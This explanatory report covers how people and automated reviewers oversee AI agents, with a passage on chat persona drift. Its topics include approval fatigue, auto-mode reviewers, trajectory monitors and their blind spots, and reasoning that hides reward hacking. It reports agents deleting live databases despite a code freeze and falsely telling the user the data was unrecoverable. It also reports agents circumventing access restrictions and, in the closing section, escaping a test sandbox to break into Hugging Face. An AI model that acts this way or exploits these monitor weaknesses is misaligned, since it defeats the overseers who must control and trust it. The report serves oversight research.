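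The measure would be an imperfect alarm. In a separate test, the researchers had a model play a character and then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between distance from the usual character and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the normal end of the axis were rarely harmful, so the measure could at least help a company choose which conversations to examine.

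Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold a model in place. Their method, activation capping, replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, and the rule adds 2*v* to bring it back to 5. A model at 7 stays where it is. In two of the models this cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. For gradual drift the evidence is a handful of replayed conversations, in which the capped models behaved better. None of the three models was among the most advanced, and most of the users were simulated.

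Sessions with real people show a similar rise. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports some kind of drift in 160 of 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant. In sessions on physical wellness, drift affected 3 percent of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of a conversation and 38 percent about two-thirds of the way through. Drift affected about 10 percent of turns across all sessions, but that figure doesn't show how much more common it could be later in a conversation.

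Coding may be more prone to drift than the 15-turn conversations suggested. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models by pausing a long coding session at 12 points and asking each model the same 25 questions. Drift was common, although some models hardly changed. The test scored the style of the answers, so a model could drift and still write good code. Models returned to their normal style after the insertion of one exchange that restated their role and showed the expected kind of answer. Drift that affects how an agent carries out its task is harder to measure.

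OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If this means that 95 percent of individual answers are reliable, and if failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky messages has a 64 percent chance of at least one bad answer.

In May 2026 OpenAI began to address warning signs spread over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next for a limited period. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier messages. In deliberately difficult tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm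 to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

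## 2025 and 2026: people approving and interrupting agents

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it. An agent runs commands, edits files and calls other companies' services itself, so its user has to stop a bad step before or while it happens. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users could instead turn on automatic approval, watch the agent work and interrupt it, which moved them from in the loop to on the loop.

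Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) measured how people approved and interrupted agents across millions of interactions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them. A turn began when Claude started working and ended when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

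Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions.

The two can rise together because they are alternative ways of stopping an agent. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. But this switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and if automatic approval covered 20 percent of new users' turns and 40 percent of experienced users', people would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and only 1 percent of the others:

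0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

Experienced users may also notice trouble sooner, or set harder tasks. Anthropic sees the rise as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, 32 percent of cases involved users stepping in to add missing information or make corrections, and 17 percent involved Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

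Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 8,000 of them, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Newer figures show people relying on the permission prompts even less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts that did appear.

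A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But checking each one takes a lot of time. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 50 minutes on them at half a minute each, but only a little over three minutes if they clicked "yes" after two seconds. Users refused 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when an agent asks them about a whole approach.

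### Deletions that took seconds

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote afterwards that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

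That message is weak evidence of the exact time, since the same agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. But the deletion was over in seconds, so even a two-second approval would have been slow by comparison. The freeze did not make the agent wait for approval because it was only an instruction. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

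Other users have found written rules just as unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects reports including one of an agent that kept submitting code changes despite explicit rules against it, and one of an agent that used a different tool to read files in a forbidden folder.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes how, on 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. While doing a routine task in a test environment, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

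Nine seconds is too short for someone on the loop to notice the command, understand it and stop it. The command identified the database's storage only by a string of letters and digits, so a person would first have had to look up what the storage contained. An approval prompt would have made the command wait while they did this, although a user in the habit of clicking "yes" might not have checked.

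PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's programming interface had not required confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company later recovered the data. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions through the interface that the agent used took effect immediately, and users could not reverse them. Railway has since added the delay there too, giving users two days to undo a deletion.

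A less certain report comes from a Reddit post that its writer later deleted. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays the post's claim that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in September 2026. Someone watching could have interrupted the deletion partway through, but at 468 files a second, Claude Code would have deleted more than 9,000 files while that person thought for 20 seconds.

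### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that careless approval is part of a larger problem in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge an agent's steps while pursuing their own goals, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Most of the steps are fine, so users start to rely on shortcuts. One study the paper cites found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users' own skills also fade with disuse, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

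Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a company counts each approval as a success and trains its agent to earn more of them. A tired user readily approves a short, confident summary, so training favors such summaries, which give the next user less to question. Something similar happened in 2025, when an OpenAI update that drew on users' approval made its model flatter them. For agents, this feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

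The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a single session. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker and comes largely from other work, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial tasks in controlled settings, so researchers know little about how people oversee these systems at work.

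Samir Passi, one of the three, also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study published in July. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary scientific tasks. The team examined outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. It found that some results that seemed finished depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

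From this work Passi and Singh derive four conditions for oversight. Users need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it, which is Wiener's point about the off switch. Without these conditions, users take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The laboratory study shows how much people can miss when a result looks plausible, but it does not measure how often live supervision fails.

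These researchers propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together. For important decisions, users would write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would schedule breaks and regular periods of work without AI, and would plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them. A reviewer who missed an error could be given a rest or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results. Passi and Singh ask builders to make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and ask employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find.

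### Automatic review before an action runs

Anthropic and OpenAI have instead handed most approvals to another AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works in Claude Code. Reading files needs no review. Edits inside the project don't either, because the user can check and reverse them later. The other model reviews the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

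The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first check flags anything doubtful. A second check reasons about each flagged action and either blocks or allows it. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

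That 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access to files and the network. Its Auto-review feature approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative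 in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The companies' main results are:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People, one planted command each | 86.4% | No figure |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% | No figure |
| Auto mode, real actions by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of artificial cases | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

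The first two rows come from the experiment Anthropic commissioned, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, the setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

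People refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. If each tester had reviewed whatever auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Willison drew attention to the 11 percent that auto mode missed, which is a lot if a missed command deletes a company's data.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each.

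Independent tests have been harsher, mainly because they used unclear instructions. The first, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, according to a summary in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Anthropic later strengthened auto mode with help from the safety company Apollo Research, and the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got through fell from 12 percent to 7. In November, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested a newer version and found that Claude Code's reviewer misjudged 32 of 76 actions, counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

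A reviewer can also approve a requested action without knowing what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed a requested database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative runs each command in a sandbox first and shows the reviewer what changed. This system blocked the update, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the necessary part. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the extra evidence.

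### What each side answers

Trębacz and colleagues argue that asking people for approval too often is dangerous because frustrated users turn off the sandbox or write rules that allow almost anything. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program. Adding questions to each approval prompt would give people more reason to loosen these controls. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that discourage overreliance, so they propose reserving the questions for decisions that need human judgment.

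They also accept automatic checks, but only for properties that require no judgment. Deciding whether an action falls within what the user meant requires judgment, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors of this kind. They think better explanations and records won't be enough either, because a tired person reads them badly. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise because its user becomes complacent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but those people will have had little practice if auto mode has handled everything else.

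OpenAI and Anthropic don't present their reviewers as complete protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that it doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but its later experiment suggests that few people do. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

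Neither side has tested a rested, well-informed person against an automatic reviewer on the same difficult actions. The two could also work together, with a person reviewing only the actions that the automatic reviewer blocks. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and auto mode blocks 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. Of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. About 18 percent of the person's prompts would then involve danger, instead of 0.1 percent. Mackworth's successors found that people detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so people might pay more attention to the prompts.

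When auto mode blocks an action, it normally leaves Claude to look for another route instead of asking a person. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Even a person who saw every blocked action would miss the 11 dangerous ones that the reviewer allowed. They would also miss any harm that built up from steps that each looked acceptable, which only a monitor that reads the whole run could find.

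## 2025 and 2026: automatic detection on long agent runs

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can compare each step with the original request as well as with the step before it. For example, suppose a clinic's website tells patients how much of a treatment their insurance will pay for, and the clinic asks an agent to make the page load in under two seconds and keep the amounts accurate.

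| Step | What the agent does | Loading time | How old the amounts can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measures the page | 4.0 seconds | Always current |
| 2 | Compresses the images | 3.3 seconds | Always current |
| 3 | Stores each insurer's answer for ten minutes | 2.6 seconds | Ten minutes |
| 4 | Stores the answers for a day instead | 1.9 seconds | One day |
| 5 | Shows the last stored answer if an insurer's system is slow | 1.7 seconds | No limit |
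| 6 | Changes a test that fails because the amounts are old | 1.7 seconds | No limit |

Programmers do all of these things, often for good reasons, but a patient may now see what the insurance covered last month. Someone who compared each step only with the one before it, a moving baseline, might approve all six. The clinic's instruction is a fixed baseline, and the last column shows the run moving away from it. It is still hard to say which step was the mistake, because step 3 already lets the amounts go slightly out of date, step 4 makes the error large enough to matter, and step 6 removes the check that would have revealed it.

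### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as making a profit, that it could pursue only at the expense of another, such as cutting the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails from staff and investors that supported the other goal, but it was never instructed to switch.

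If φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal, the drift score is

φ(without pressure) − φ(under pressure)

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that invests 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agents to ignore the competing goal reduced drift significantly in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

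In other runs, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. Part of this drift was inaction, because agents failed to sell shares they had bought for the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly copy the patterns in their own record as it grows.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified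 the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and after a long temporary phase only GPT-5.1 did.

Agents often continue work that another agent or an earlier session began. A monitor that starts reading at the handover has the same weakness as the models that took over, because its only baseline is the drifted state. It needs the original instructions and an independent record of the state of the work when it began.

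Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini had trouble sticking to the goal until the prompt said that the money to invest included shares the fund already held. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents drifted more from instructions that went against values such as security and privacy (for example, instructions to put efficiency ahead of security) than from instructions that supported those values. A monitor that looks only for dangerous steps would probably miss an agent that ignored its instructions to be more careful.

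These experiments show how drift can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. The investment runs lasted about 30 to 50 steps, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. *ContextEcho* used 57 real coding sessions, but measured only style. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that work together, is based on simulation and theory, so its figures don't come from agents in actual use.

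### Three ways to score a run

Someone who wants to train a detector needs runs that went wrong, preferably with the faulty step marked. Real examples are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, made their own from 34,436 successful runs in fields such as mathematics, programming and web browsing. They treated each run as follows:

1. They chose a step, usually one in the middle of the run.
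2. They altered it by inserting an error, adding a pointless detour, or making the task impossible or already finished.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from there.
4. A program recorded the altered step as the place where the run went wrong.

This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which the researchers paired with their originals. People who checked 500 of the examples agreed with the marked step 94.5 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model to classify a run as normal or faulty and identify the first faulty step. In use, the detector would check the agent at regular intervals. After an alarm, the agent would return to the state before the faulty step and try again. This can undo a file edit but not a sent email.

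TrajAD scored 81.8 percent on F1, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of faults found. The best untrained model scored 70.4 percent. TrajAD also identified the exact step where the error occurred and described the error roughly correctly in 53.75 percent of cases, while the untrained models did so in less than 10 percent. A version of the detector tested on a field left out of its training recognized faulty runs about as well, but located the step only 38.25 percent of the time.

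Half of the test runs were faulty, a much higher share than most operators would see. The published scores imply that TrajAD flags roughly 17 percent of normal runs. If only one run in 100 were faulty, 10,000 runs would produce about 80 correct alerts and 1,700 false ones. Fewer than 5 percent of the alerts would be correct.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, gave priority to speed. A program turns each step into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network reads these lists in order and compresses the whole run into 128 numbers, and another network does the same for the description of the task. Training on 5,752 normal runs brings each run close to its own task and pushes it away from other tasks. If *d* is the distance between two sets of numbers, the penalty during training is

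max(0, *d*(task, its own run) − *d*(task, another run) + 1)

A task at distance 0.4 from its own run and 1.1 from another has a penalty of 0.3. The penalty disappears once the other run is at least 1 further from the task than its own run is. The network must also reconstruct the steps from the 128 numbers, and training adds half the reconstruction error to the penalty. The network therefore learns which plans suit a task and which steps normally follow one another. A run that fits badly on these measures raises an alarm.

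Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per check on a graphics chip, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for three commercial language models acting as judges. Over a 100-step run with a check after every step, it adds about 3 seconds and a judge adds 56 to 74. On artificial faults, Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.92, against 0.95 for the best judge. It caught 86 percent of 3,802 attacks from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 failures in systems with several agents. Those two collections contained no normal runs, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent on both.

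Trajectory Guard does worse on longer runs because it compresses every run into 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten, and a coding agent can take hundreds of steps.

The artificial faults are also unlike gradual drift. GPT-5 made them by inserting one to three steps that didn't belong. In one example, an agent dealing with a customer's phone contract suddenly searches for new apps to download. Each step the clinic's agent takes follows naturally from the one before, so a high score on inserted steps is weak evidence that a detector would catch its drift.

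Artificial examples can also contain accidental clues. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) reports this problem in an early set of test cases about leaked personal data. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have done well by learning that pattern. Two leading language models had checked the cases and approved them all. Correcting the bias overturned three of Xu's findings.

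*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduces the Intent Drift Score, which is meant to detect gradual change. As a conversation grows, a program measures signals about its meaning, structure and development over time, and combines them into one number. The score never falls as the conversation gets longer, so an agent that has drifted can't lower it by behaving well for a while. But small harmless departures may also add up. If the alarm sounds at 0.6 and a long conversation has reached 0.55, even 40 turns spent exactly on the task will not bring the score down. A CUSUM avoids this by subtracting an allowance from each reading.

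The score's correlation with human ratings of drift was above 0.82, so it accounted for at least two-thirds of the variation in those ratings. It also detected drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, but these are weak baselines because they mainly count the words that two texts share. The tests used dialogues and planning tasks. A text-based score may not detect when an agent that changes files leaves its task, because the agent's messages can still sound relevant.

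### Monitors that fail on long records

Many companies use a general language model as the monitor. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models in this role on runs in which an agent read a user's emails and paid back money she owed to friends. The researchers made pairs of runs that differed only in one violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. They lengthened the runs with harmless email and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens. The monitor rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

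suspicion gap = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs

A monitor that scores harmful runs 4.0 for suspicion and harmless ones 2.2 has a gap of 1.8. According to the paper's summary, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are slightly less extreme, with the gap shrinking to about zero in runs of over 50,000 tokens. At that length, its score no longer helped in choosing which runs to investigate.

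As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had one model read the whole run and write a short ledger of relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive money and who did. A second model then scored the run from the ledger alone. This raised the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation in the longest runs. But the researchers wrote separate instructions for each type, which required knowing in advance what the ledger should contain. The weakest model gained little on the harder types. The ledger also helped with a failure in which Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess most runs of one type because it mistook the question for a request to help with a crime. Operators of such monitors should count a refusal as an alert, because otherwise the run passes unchecked.

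The runs were synthetic and short by current standards, since coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens. The newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 still missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Checking a run at several points helped. Reminders placed throughout the record helped with obvious attacks but not subtle ones. Models differ a good deal, and two of the seven that Xu tested were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

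Giving a monitor less to read works when the problem is a single bad action. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied monitors that approve planned actions before an agent carries them out. They made pairs of plans for a shop's customer service agent that were identical except for the last action, which was right in one plan and wrong in the other. They varied how many actions the monitor reviewed at once.

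| Actions reviewed together | Opus 4.8: wrong plans caught | Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: wrong plans caught | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 99.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 99.5% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When they review eight planned actions at a time, both monitors reject everything, including the correct plans. A company that looked only at the wrong plans would still choose this setting, because every wrong plan is caught. The monitors reject so much mostly because they lack information, rather than because the plans are long. The agent hasn't yet carried out the first seven actions, so their results don't exist. When Han and colleagues gave one model, Llama 3.3, the missing results, the difference between its catch rate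 and its false rejection rate rose from 3.5 to 49 percentage points.

Short reviews miss drift that is visible only across many steps, so a monitor also needs some memory of earlier steps. Xu cites an experiment on attacks spread over a series of code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93 to 47 percent. It did substantially better than monitors that just read more of the history. This supports the idea behind the ledger, though nearly half of the attacks still escaped.

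Some faults leave no trace in a single record, however well the monitor reads it. Suppose an assistant serves many customers and tells one of them, "Your delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." If the address belongs to someone else, this is a leak, but the record looks the same either way. Xu expresses the limit as

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if good and bad runs produce identical records and 1 if their records never coincide. Accuracy here is the average of the share of bad runs blocked and the share of good runs approved. With a TV of 0.4, no monitor can do better than 70 percent.

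Language models fell well short of this limit. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address, a 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models averaged 60.9 percent. Telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average by about 25 points. For leaks that can't be detected from a single record, Xu had the system run the same request again with the other customer's data changed. Comparing the two answers under an explicit rule gave 90 percent accuracy. Running a request twice is practical for a question about an address, but a long coding job would take hours more, and repeating an action such as a payment could itself do harm.

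### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents on real work using what GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls offline monitoring, in which a separate model reads the records of agents' actions and people examine whatever it flags. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. It reviews a run within 30 minutes of its end and assigns it a category and a severity level.

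About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before it found an approach that complied. OpenAI discovered that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but didn't stop.

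At this volume, even a very low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 30 million runs, it would produce 30,000 false alerts in five months, or about 200 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people over that period. If one run in 100,000 contained serious misconduct and the monitor caught 90 percent of those, the reviewers would have 270 real cases to find among more than 30,000 alerts, or less than 1 percent. They would probably begin to miss some of them, as Mackworth's observers did.

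OpenAI's actual rate of moderate alerts was far lower. Assuming 30 million runs again, 1,000 alerts is one in every 30,000 runs. A rate this low lets people review alerts carefully, but it does not show how much the monitor missed, which OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet measure with confidence on real work. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is a low standard, because employees report only what they notice. The monitor also caught every case in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI described this test as easier in several respects than real use.

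Less than 0.1 percent of the agents' activity was outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be up to 30,000 of 30 million runs. Most of it came from custom or local setups. As with JPMorgan's missing orders, the monitor would never detect a problem that occurred only in those setups.

The 30 minutes begin only when a run ends. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour run, the alert may come 3 hours and 20 minutes later. OpenAI has mostly used these reviews to improve instructions and safeguards, but a review that late could not have saved a database that an agent deleted in nine seconds. OpenAI said faster review would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

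A model may also be a poor judge of agents built on the same model. If GPT-5.4 had learned to treat some bad habit as normal, a GPT-5.4 monitor might not flag it. OpenAI reduces this risk by having several monitors, including older models, read each run. Some risk remains because models from one company share much of their training. In March, OpenAI reported that it had seen no sign that its agents had motives beyond completing the task. Four months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

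### How far written reasoning can be trusted

OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This can reveal an intention before any harm is done, but only if the model writes down what it is going to do. A training experiment at Google shows how training can change what a model writes down (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

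Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring had penalized the model for shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

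Someone who tracked how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that training was going well. But a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had no evidence of 11.2% of the shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where scoring excluded the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

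A brief or weak penalty on a model's reasoning may have little effect, while a sustained one could teach the model to leave things out. OpenAI accidentally scored the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear sign that they had become harder to monitor. It could not rule out effects that are hard to measure, and it expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning less informative. The company still aims to keep reasoning out of the scoring.

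Besides training, another concern is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet. At the end of Google's experiment, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remains worth reading. But a monitor also has to check the actions and their results, because a lack of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that a run was clean.

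## May to July 2026: the agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did not cover the security tests the company ran on new models in the summer of 2026. In July, agents in one of those tests, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see how capable the models were, and relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, with no access to the internet or to other agents.

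The agents shared one service, Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and gives times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
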